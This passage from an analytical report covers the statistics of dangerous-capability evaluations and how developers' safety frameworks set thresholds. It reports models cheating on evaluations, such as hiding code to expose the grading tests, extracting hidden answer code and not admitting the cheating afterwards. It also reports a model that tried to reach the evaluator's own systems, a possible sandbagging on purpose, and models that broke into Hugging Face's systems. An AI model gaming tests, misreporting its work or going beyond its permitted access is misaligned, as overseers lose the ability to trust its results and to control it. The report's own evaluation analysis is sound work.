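| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | 74% to 100% | 98% to 100% |

Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can do the task in that setup, but a risk modeller still cannot tell from them whether an attacker with three attempts will usually fail or almost always succeed.

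When every attempt fails, the test only sets an upper limit on the success rate. If the success rate is p, ten independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>10</sup>. This is 5% when p is 26%, so ten failures rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. But they don't rule out 26% itself, and at that rate an attacker with ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Likewise, 100 failures don't rule out a 95% chance of success for an attacker with 100 attempts.

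To reach a reassuring conclusion, she needs far more attempts than the attacker will make. Suppose she wants to show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success. The success rate must then be low enough that 1,000 attempts all fail at least 95% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>1,000</sup> = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.005%, or about 1 in 19,500

She needs enough failures in a row to rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence:

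(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n = 1,000 × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58,400

This would cost about $580,000 for a single task at $10 an attempt, the average in AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens. It would cost nearly $10 million at $168 an attempt, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

An evaluator may learn more from how the attempts failed than from the number of failures alone. Suppose a model fails ten attempts at a 32-step attack, after completing 16 steps on average. It has completed 160 steps and failed at ten, a success rate of about 94% per step. If all steps were equally hard, it would finish the whole attack about 14% of the time, despite having no successes so far. If the later steps are harder, the true rate could be close to zero, so the evaluator needs to test those steps separately.

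### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much weight to give a test in which no attempt succeeds. Kaur mainly discusses prompts that might produce harmful answers, but the same calculation works for attempts at a dangerous task. It compares two hypotheses, an elevated success rate p<sub>u</sub> and an acceptable rate p<sub>s</sub>. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is how probable it is under the first hypothesis compared with the second:

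likelihood ratio = ((1 − p<sub>u</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>s</sub>))<sup>n</sup>

Multiplying the earlier odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, suppose someone thinks rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, then sees 520 clean trials, as many as there are harmful requests in the widely used AdvBench set. The ratio is 0.07, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio would be 0.77, and the probability would fall only to 44%.

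It takes about −ln(ratio) / (p<sub>u</sub> − p<sub>s</sub>) clean trials to reach a given ratio, where p<sub>u</sub> is the elevated success rate and p<sub>s</sub> is the acceptable one. If the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, cutting the odds tenfold (a ratio of 0.1) takes 458 trials for an elevated rate of 1%, 4,602 for 0.1% and 46,049 for 0.01%. Kaur bases the required ratio on the stakes. If missing a danger would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds start even, the ratio must fall to 0.01, which takes about twice as many trials as a tenfold cut.

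Any limit on the number of trials therefore limits how low an elevated rate a test can usefully check for. With at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds that the rate is elevated if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that below this boundary, evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. The boundary depends on the hypotheses being compared. If the alternative to an elevated rate is a rate of zero, the same number of trials can halve the odds for elevated rates half as high.

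Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed harm. With 520 trials and an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. But that rate would produce about five harms on average, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. In the same 520 trials, a single harm is evidence of elevated risk only if the elevated rate is below about 0.27%, and it outweighs a clean result if that rate is below about 0.13%. These comparisons don't help a developer who claims that a model can't do something at all, because one genuine success refutes that claim.

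### Checking that the test can detect the capability

A clean test result is reassuring only if the test would have found the capability had it been present. Kaur expresses this by replacing the two success rates with q<sub>1</sub>, the probability that a test finds the capability in a model that has it, and q<sub>0</sub>, the probability that it reports the capability in a model that is acceptably safe. The likelihood ratio of n clean results is then ((1 − q<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − q<sub>0</sub>))<sup>n</sup>.

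Suppose a red team spends a month trying to get a model to design an attack and fails. If such a campaign would succeed 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 10% of the time with a safe one, the failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the success rate with a safe model were instead 85%, the failure would cut those odds by only a third. If the campaign would succeed 5% of the time with a dangerous model and never with a safe one, the failure would cut the odds by only 5%.

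To estimate q<sub>1</sub>, evaluators need a *positive control*, a model they already know has the capability. They run the same test on it and count how often they find the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models are one kind of control, because the designers knew what the models could do with the password. Kaur says AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability.

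A control helps only if it resembles the model under test. If the new model recognises the test and behaves differently, or is harder to prompt, the control will make the test look better than it is. Estimating q<sub>0</sub> is harder, because evaluators would need a model they already know is safe.

### When attempts are not independent

All of these calculations assume independent trials. That assumption is reasonable for repeated attempts at one network if the evaluator resets everything between attempts, but it often fails when the trials cover many tasks. Benchmark designers write many prompts from the same templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur also warns that if an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply, the whole exchange counts as one trial.

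A common correction for related trials divides their number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. For repeated attempts at different tasks, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. That share was about 30% in GPT-6 Astra's four attempts at each of 262 compiled programs. Its 1,048 attempts are equivalent to only about 550 independent ones for estimating its average success rate, and to even fewer because many of the programs shared source code.

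Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate and recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each task has its own success rate and the rates follow a Beta distribution. Suppose a model fails 25 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and ρ is 0.1. If the 500 attempts were independent, they would rule out average success rates above 0.6%. Under the beta-binomial model, they are worth about 250 independent attempts, which raises the limit to about 1.2%, compared with 2% under the simple correction. Similarly, an evaluator would learn a lot about one network from 58,400 failures against it, but little about other networks.

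It also matters whether a test counts prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would get a harmful response.

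### Successes that are not genuine

A model can also pass a test without doing what the evaluators meant to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions for one task to reveal the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

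METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended on how it scored these attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not reported |

An attempt in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, and scoring it as a success can overstate it. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider the figure from any of these three methods a robust measurement.

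AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts to cheat in 7.8% of Claude Mythos Preview's runs, the lowest rate of the five models tested, and in 14.1% of GPT-5.4's, the highest. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model.

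These rates include failed attempts to cheat, so they don't measure how much cheating inflated the models' scores. They are also lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable, because they did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong in less than half of cases. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts for the capability results it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful cheat.

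False successes distort the results most when real ones are rare. If a model solves the task in 0.5% of attempts and cheats its way to a pass in another 1%, the measured rate is three times too high. Checking rare successes takes little work, because an evaluator who sees one success in 200 attempts needs to read only one transcript to decide whether it was genuine.

A risk modeller cares whether a shortcut that a model used in a test would also exist in a real attack. A model that finds a published solution on the internet has not shown that it could attack a new target. But a model that breaks into a machine outside the scope of the task may have shown the skill that worries her, because a criminal would not stay within that scope.

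### Failures that are not genuine

A model can also fail because the task is broken. A configuration mistake made one of AISI's cyber tasks impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. Without the alert, the failures might have looked like a lack of skill. If a tenth of the tasks in a test are impossible, even a perfect model will score only 90%.

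AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that tight budgets can hide a model's ability, especially in newer AI agents. A model may also fail on purpose if it recognises a test and has a reason to look less capable.

False failures are harder to find than false successes because there are usually many more failures to check. Evaluators can start by testing whether a human expert or another model can solve each task under the same limits. If neither can, the task may be broken or just very hard, and evaluators need to examine it more closely.

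### Using results from related tasks

Ten failures at one task are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% if the evaluator considers that task alone. She can often narrow this range with the AI model's results on similar tasks. A *hierarchical model* estimates each task's success rate together with the distribution of rates across tasks. Differences between attempts at the same task show how much of the variation is chance. If results differ between tasks by more than chance would explain, the tasks must differ in difficulty.

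*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that AISI developed for this kind of analysis. They applied it to GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, using models available in early 2025 and about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial statistical model, which gives each task its own distribution of possible success rates, predicted the results better than a binomial one.

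In the spread set from the earlier arithmetic, ten failures at a task cut its estimated success rate from 10% to 0.9%. They also leave only a 5% chance that the true rate is above about 5%, whereas the ten failures on their own would allow a rate as high as 26%.

Hierarchical statistical models pull each task's estimated success rate towards the average for its group, which reduces the effect of luck when there are few attempts. The narrower uncertainty range this gives is justified only if the task resembles the others in the group. If an AI model is poor at most cyber tasks but unusually good at one dangerous task, the estimate will understate its success rate on that task until there are enough attempts at it to outweigh the results from the others.

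Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule can mislead when one model has made far fewer attempts. Three successes in ten give an interval of 7% to 65%, which contains the interval for 500 successes in 1,000, about 47% to 53%. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the first model is as good as the second or much worse.

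### Deciding when to stop

Most evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance and use the same number for every task, even when some estimates are already precise. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, an AISI program that decides during a test whether to continue. It repeatedly updates the range of plausible success rates for each task and for the whole group, and stops when the range is narrower than a chosen width. It can also stop when further attempts barely narrow the range.

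Pilditch tried optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, most with 200 questions and ten attempts per question. Researchers ran every attempt and recorded where optstop would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, or 59% to 84% where answers were scored as right or wrong. The scores at those stopping points differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. Optstop would save less in a test with fewer planned attempts.

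These savings come from tests where the average score matters. Stopping early is riskier when the question is whether a model ever succeeds, because a run of failures quickly produces a narrow range near zero, even if the next attempt would have succeeded. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the limit, so with the default limit of five percentage points, the range must be narrower than one point before testing stops. This safeguard never applied in Pilditch's main experiment, because the lowest score was about 5%, but a separate analysis tested it.

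One percentage point may still be too wide for a dangerous task. An attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate were just under 1%, but no chance if it were zero. An evaluator worried about repeated attempts should set a much narrower limit for dangerous tasks, perhaps using runs saved on other tasks.

The method also needs the tasks to come in random order and the results within each group to be comparable. If the easy tasks came first, the early results would overstate the final score. Pilditch reports that in one set of simulations, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time contained it only about 80% of the time, and warns that the ranges may also be too narrow when success rates are near 0% or 100%.

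### From a failed test to a claim of inability

Even with a very precise estimate of a model's failure rate, a developer who claims that the model is incapable of causing some harm has to rely on further assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart identify three for existing models:

- The evaluators have thought of every way in which the model could cause the harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task it stands in for.
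- The evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

The second assumption fails if there is another route to the same harm. A model that can't exploit software flaws may fail a test of breaking into networks, but an attacker could still use it to trick an employee into revealing a password. Barnett and Thiergart think all three assumptions may be justifiable for misuse by people, if evaluators understand the threats at least as well as attackers do and have better access to the model. They see no clear way to justify the assumptions for an AI system acting on its own, because it may find routes to harm that no human has considered.

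Predicting that future models will be safe takes more assumptions. Developers often look for *precursor* abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a dangerous ability may not need the expected precursor, or may appear so soon afterward that tests don't detect it in time.

One reply is that evaluators rarely rely on a single failed test, because they also know how similar models performed, how fast models have been improving and how far the result is from the dangerous level. METR used this kind of argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks from automating AI research or from models copying themselves without control. It found that the new model was a small improvement and that no changes to its design or training were critical to risk. The model's estimated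 time horizon was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, in line with the trend.

When a model scores far below a dangerous level, ruling out the capability requires a much weaker assumption about how well the testers elicited it. Suppose automating AI research required a time horizon of at least a month of work, or about 170 hours. Even from the top of METR's estimated range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, better elicitation would have had to raise the model's time horizon about 29-fold to reach that level.

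That margin was much smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under METR's usual scoring, the top of the range was 40 hours, so a fourfold increase would have closed it. With cheating scored as success, the estimate was already far above 170 hours. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This evidence is reasonable, but it relies partly on figures from the model's own developer.

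Trends and comparison models also have weaknesses. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model's abilities may jump suddenly, and a trend based on earlier models can't rule this out. If evaluators have missed the same ability in every model they have tested, comparing the new model with the old ones won't reveal it. A comparison is stronger if the older model has been widely used for a long time, because many people with different skills and tools have had a chance to find what the evaluators missed.

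## How safety frameworks turn success rates into threshold decisions

After testing a model, its developer has to decide whether to release it and with what protections. Many leading developers have published a *safety framework*, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and sets out what the developer will do if a model has one. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, covers frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and mainly describes what the Forum's own members do. According to the report, tests serve much the same purpose under every framework: establishing whether a model has any of the capabilities the developer specified in advance. Someone therefore has to turn a success rate into a yes or a no before the developer can decide.

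Regulators now rely on safety frameworks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, AI companies can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. Vague thresholds make this harder to decide. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, lists the risk that a model enables large cyberattacks by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. People could reasonably disagree about whether tripling an amateur's success rate from 1% to 3% is significant.

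### What the thresholds state

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with a High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a single list of thresholds, each paired with the protections that Anthropic plans for itself and recommends to the whole industry. The table shows some of the thresholds in the two documents.

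| Threshold | Who uses the model | Numbers for success, time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry: "meaningful" help in creating known threats | Novices with a basic technical background | None |
| OpenAI, High, cyber: removes bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber: exploits unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets | Nobody guides the model, or someone gives it only a high-level goal | None |
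| OpenAI, Critical, self-improvement: fully automates AI research | OpenAI | One sign is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons: "significantly" helps to make and use them | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | None |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons: replaces scarce experts | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates | None |
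| Anthropic, automated research: replaces researchers or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Anthropic | Up to five times the human cost, or twice the pace of progress |

None of these definitions includes a number of attempts or a success rate. If a model completed an attack on a reasonably hardened target once in 200 attempts, OpenAI's evaluators would have to decide whether it had "automated" such attacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It adds that models might greatly increase what human attackers can do before they automate anything.

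Anthropic's research threshold comes closest to stating the effort involved. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. This cost limit also limits the number of attempts. Suppose one attempt at a research project costs half as much as hiring a human researcher to do it. A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs ten attempts on average, which cost five times as much as the human, so it just meets the limit. A model that succeeds 5% of the time needs 20 attempts, which cost ten times as much as the human. This assumes that checking which attempt succeeded costs nothing.

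Progress at twice the normal pace also counts as crossing the threshold if automated research could plausibly explain much of the speedup. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If progress is normally a ninefold increase a year, counting both computing power and more efficient methods, twice the pace is an 81-fold increase a year.

Even with these numbers, the threshold has been hard to turn into a workable rule, as Anthropic acknowledges. In July 2026 it decided that the threshold is not met when AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep the overall pace of progress the same.

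### Whose effort the tests have to match

OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model. The *Preparedness Framework* therefore requires evaluators to use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should include fine-tuning. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

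These requirements specify how good the attacker's tools are, but not how much effort the attacker makes. Two teams using the best scaffold available could get very different results if one made a single attempt of two million tokens and the other made 50 attempts of 100 million.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had more specific rules, using 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both with general requirements to match the effort expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. It explained that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluation was too immature to say exactly how large a buffer should be.

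Anthropic's current policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, commits the company to "significant effort" in investigating the case that its models are dangerous. Anthropic publishes its findings in a Risk Report every three to six months. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic was right that fixed numbers become outdated. Evaluators who spent exactly 1% of compute could still have missed a new scaffold that worked far better than theirs. But an outsider with access to the records could have checked whether Anthropic spent 1%, which is much easier than checking whether an effort matched that of an adversary whose skills and budget nobody has written down.

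### From scores to a finding

OpenAI's process starts with automated tests. For each one, the company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests a model may have reached a dangerous level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, then reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a closer investigation, such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study. OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment" informed by the scores. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them.

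The same score can therefore lead to different findings. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. OpenAI did not treat any model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026, so 76% was evidently not enough. Readers can't tell how close the model came without knowing both how many attempts each challenge allowed and where the indicative threshold was.

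Many assessments compare models instead of using an absolute success rate. The Frontier Model Forum describes comparisons in which a new model counts as safe enough if it scores consistently lower than a model that developers have already judged safe. This takes little work and makes the exact number of attempts less important, provided that both models get the same number. But if the developers were wrong about the older model, they will repeat the mistake with the new one.

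Other assessments test for a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as the laboratory skill a novice would need to make a biological weapon. If the model can't supply it, the developer concludes that the bottleneck remains. The Forum's most demanding type of assessment simulates a large part of an attack and compares how often people succeed with and without the model. Hong and colleagues' eight-week biology trial had this design. Such a trial gives a success rate for a particular kind of user and amount of time, which is close to what a threshold should specify. But a developer whose threshold is "meaningful" help would still have to decide whether a result as imprecise as that trial's meets it.

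The same data can put a model above or below a threshold, depending on the scoring rule. Suppose a developer sets an indicative threshold of 60% on Spence and colleagues' test with 262 compiled programs. GPT-5.6 Sol is below it, with success in 55.8% of single attempts, but above it at 68.7% if a program counts as solved when any of four attempts succeeds. Mythos 5.1 also crosses the threshold under that rule, rising from 53.9% to 61.8%. If the threshold were 80%, GPT-6 Astra would be above it on single attempts, at 88%, but below it at 73% if all four attempts had to succeed.

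McFadyen and colleagues' two-out-of-five rule is just as sensitive to the number of successes required. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt passes it only 8% of the time. If the rule required only one success, which can be all an attacker needs, the model would pass 41% of the time.

### The Astra decision

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Although OpenAI had not found that the model was Critical, it tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

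On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. By then OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the evidence about Astra and the incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It estimated that monitoring, another of its precautions, added about 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work.

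On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

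Experts also directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the machine when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control.

The announcement does not state how many attempts these exploits took, what they cost or how often Astra failed. These omissions may not matter much to the finding, because attackers can develop and check exploits in private. Counting any verified success is a reasonable rule here, though knowing the cost would help show how many attackers could afford to do the same.

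It is less clear that the published evidence meets every part of the definition. The first of the two conditions for Critical requires working exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, but the announcement describes one browser, one operating system and the flaws in V8. The condition also requires that this be done "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI summarizes its finding as "without a person guiding each step", which allows for some human help. Experts led the assessments, but the announcement does not explain how much they contributed.

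OpenAI had to judge whether success on these targets implied success on many others. Its judgement may well be right, and Astra's later results on Zero Energy are consistent with it. But others can't reproduce the judgement from the published definition and results.

### A finding and a precaution

Announcing that a model might be Critical and announcing that it is Critical are different claims, even if they lead to the same protections. Suppose that failing to protect a Critical model would be 50 times as costly as protecting a model that doesn't need it. Protection is then worthwhile if the probability, q, that the model is Critical satisfies:

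50 × q > 1 × (1 − q), so q > 1/51, or about 2%

A developer might reasonably want a probability of at least 90% before stating that a model has the capability. Between 2% and 90%, it should take precautions without claiming that the model has the capability. OpenAI published no probabilities for Astra, but its statement of 7 August fits somewhere in this range. A risk modeller who read that statement as a finding would have treated an uncertain capability as established.

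Axios reported that in December 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI was planning "as though" each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. The company's framework allows for this, since it commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before any formal decision.

The framework was less well prepared for a Critical finding. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Eleven days after saying Astra might be Critical, OpenAI still described the update as future work, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was in progress. OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development in August and continued smaller-scale work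 under stricter controls. On 1 September it concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release, though it would at first limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

A developer may also report no threshold crossing because it has not noticed one. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Anthropic stated that it had not identified any current model as past its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress, but that it might soon reach it. It also acknowledged that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again. The lack of a finding is therefore not evidence that the threshold is still far away.

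### Whether to have a line at all

A main argument for yes-or-no thresholds is that the decisions they inform are often yes-or-no too, such as whether to publish a model's weights. Setting a threshold in advance also commits a company to act before it knows how inconvenient acting will be. If staff could instead debate what to do after each result, they would rarely judge an expensive model due for release the next week dangerous enough to delay.

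Outsiders can also check whether a company kept a definite promise. Anthropic's current policy requires an external review if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. An auditor can verify whether that review took place, but would find it much harder to verify a promise to take "appropriate" care as risks grow.

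In December 2025, staff at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the AI company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. SaferAI concluded that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its commitments.

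SaferAI derived its criteria from standards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using a method its own staff helped develop, so the low scores partly reflect its view of how much a framework should contain. It graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. The grades also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. But a company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores.

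Even a definite threshold leaves room for negotiation if the company can change what crossing it requires. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its recommendations for the industry regardless of what competitors do. SaferAI warns that companies could all lower their standards if they measure their risk against one another's.

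One argument against a threshold is that it discards information. A model "below the threshold" might never succeed, or it might succeed 19% of the time under a limit of 20%. If evaluators give 100 attempts each to a model with a true success rate of 19% and another with 21%, the first will reach 20 successes about 44% of the time, and the second will fall short about 36% of the time. Verdicts on such models will often be wrong, and even when they are right, two nearly identical models will get very different protections.

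A threshold also gives a developer a reason to choose tests that will keep its model below it. Without falsifying anything, the developer can report single attempts where an attacker would make many, or set a token limit that ends most attempts early. A limit of ten million tokens would have done so for every model on The Last Ones. If the framework leaves these choices open, the developer can make them after seeing the first results.

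Anthropic's 2026 policy moves away from fixed levels for some of these reasons. An earlier version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, without prescribing a fixed list of controls. Evaluators can then use all the evidence, including the success rates. But Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate, but until they have that authority, developers largely judge their own.

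### A line that states the effort

Most objections to a yes-or-no line arise because the line is incompletely defined. A developer can keep the binary decision and define the threshold as a success rate for a stated actor, number of attempts and cost. For example, it could require extra protections if five skilled criminals with $10,000, published tools and up to 100 attempts would have at least a 10% chance of taking over a specified kind of defended network.

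If the attempts are independent, that limit corresponds to a success rate of about 0.1% per attempt. With only ten attempts, it would be about 1%. A model that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts would exceed the first rate but not the second. Developers and regulators could openly debate how many attempts are realistic, a choice that may currently be hidden in the test setup.

The definition also needs a margin for *later elicitation*, the better prompts, scaffolds and training that attackers may find after the test. Suppose the threshold is a single-attempt success rate of 10%, and the evaluators think later methods could double the rate before the next test. They could classify the model as below the threshold if twice the upper end of the confidence interval for its success rate is under 10%, and above it if the lower end is over 10%. Otherwise the result would be undecided, and the developer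 would apply the protections as a precaution.

| Successes in 100 attempts | 95% interval | Upper end, doubled | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% | 7.2% | Below the threshold |
| 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 22.6% | Undecided: protect the model and keep testing |
| 25 | 16.9% to 34.7% | 69.4% | Above the threshold |

This rule still has cutoffs, but a small change in the score at the lower one now moves a model from "below" to "undecided", and the developer has to publish the rate either way. The rule also removes the incentive to run too few tests. With ten attempts and no successes, the upper end of the interval is 31%, so the developer would have to protect the model until it gathered better evidence. The margin applies only to the upper end because an attacker can already achieve what the test achieved, as long as the test used no more resources than the attacker has.

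Developers already use most of these elements separately. Anthropic describes the team it has in mind for novel weapons and sets a cost limit for automated research, and its first policy had a numerical margin. OpenAI requires tests to match the attacker's methods and treats the results as a lower bound. Anthropic objects that specific numbers become outdated, which is a reason to give them an expiry date. It already publishes a list of changes with each new version of its policy, so readers could see whether it had raised a limit because attackers had changed or because a model was about to cross it.

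A more recent proposal illustrates why a threshold needs more than a number. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want the industry to agree on limits to model capability, based on *perplexity* and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It is precise and doesn't depend on how many attempts an attacker makes, so it doesn't measure what those attempts could achieve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different success rates at the same attack.

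Thresholds that state the effort will work better for some dangers than others. Evaluators can run 100 attempts at a simulated network in a few days and check each result automatically. They can't let 100 teams try to make a novel biological weapon, and trials with harmless substitute tasks can be slow and imprecise. For threats like this, experts would have to estimate the success rate from tests of separate steps. A developer could still state the actor, the budget and the probability it considers unacceptable, and ask the experts to estimate the rate as a range. If the range extended above the limit, the result would be undecided, and the same precautions would apply.

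## The effort-response curve: definition, fitting and two kinds of uncertainty

A threshold set at $10,000 and 100 attempts describes attackers with that budget. Others will have $50 or $5 million, and a risk modeller needs a success rate for each of them. An *effort-response curve* gives the probability of success at a stated task as a function of the effort spent. Each curve applies to one model, one level of user skill and one way of spending the effort, such as one long attempt or many short ones.

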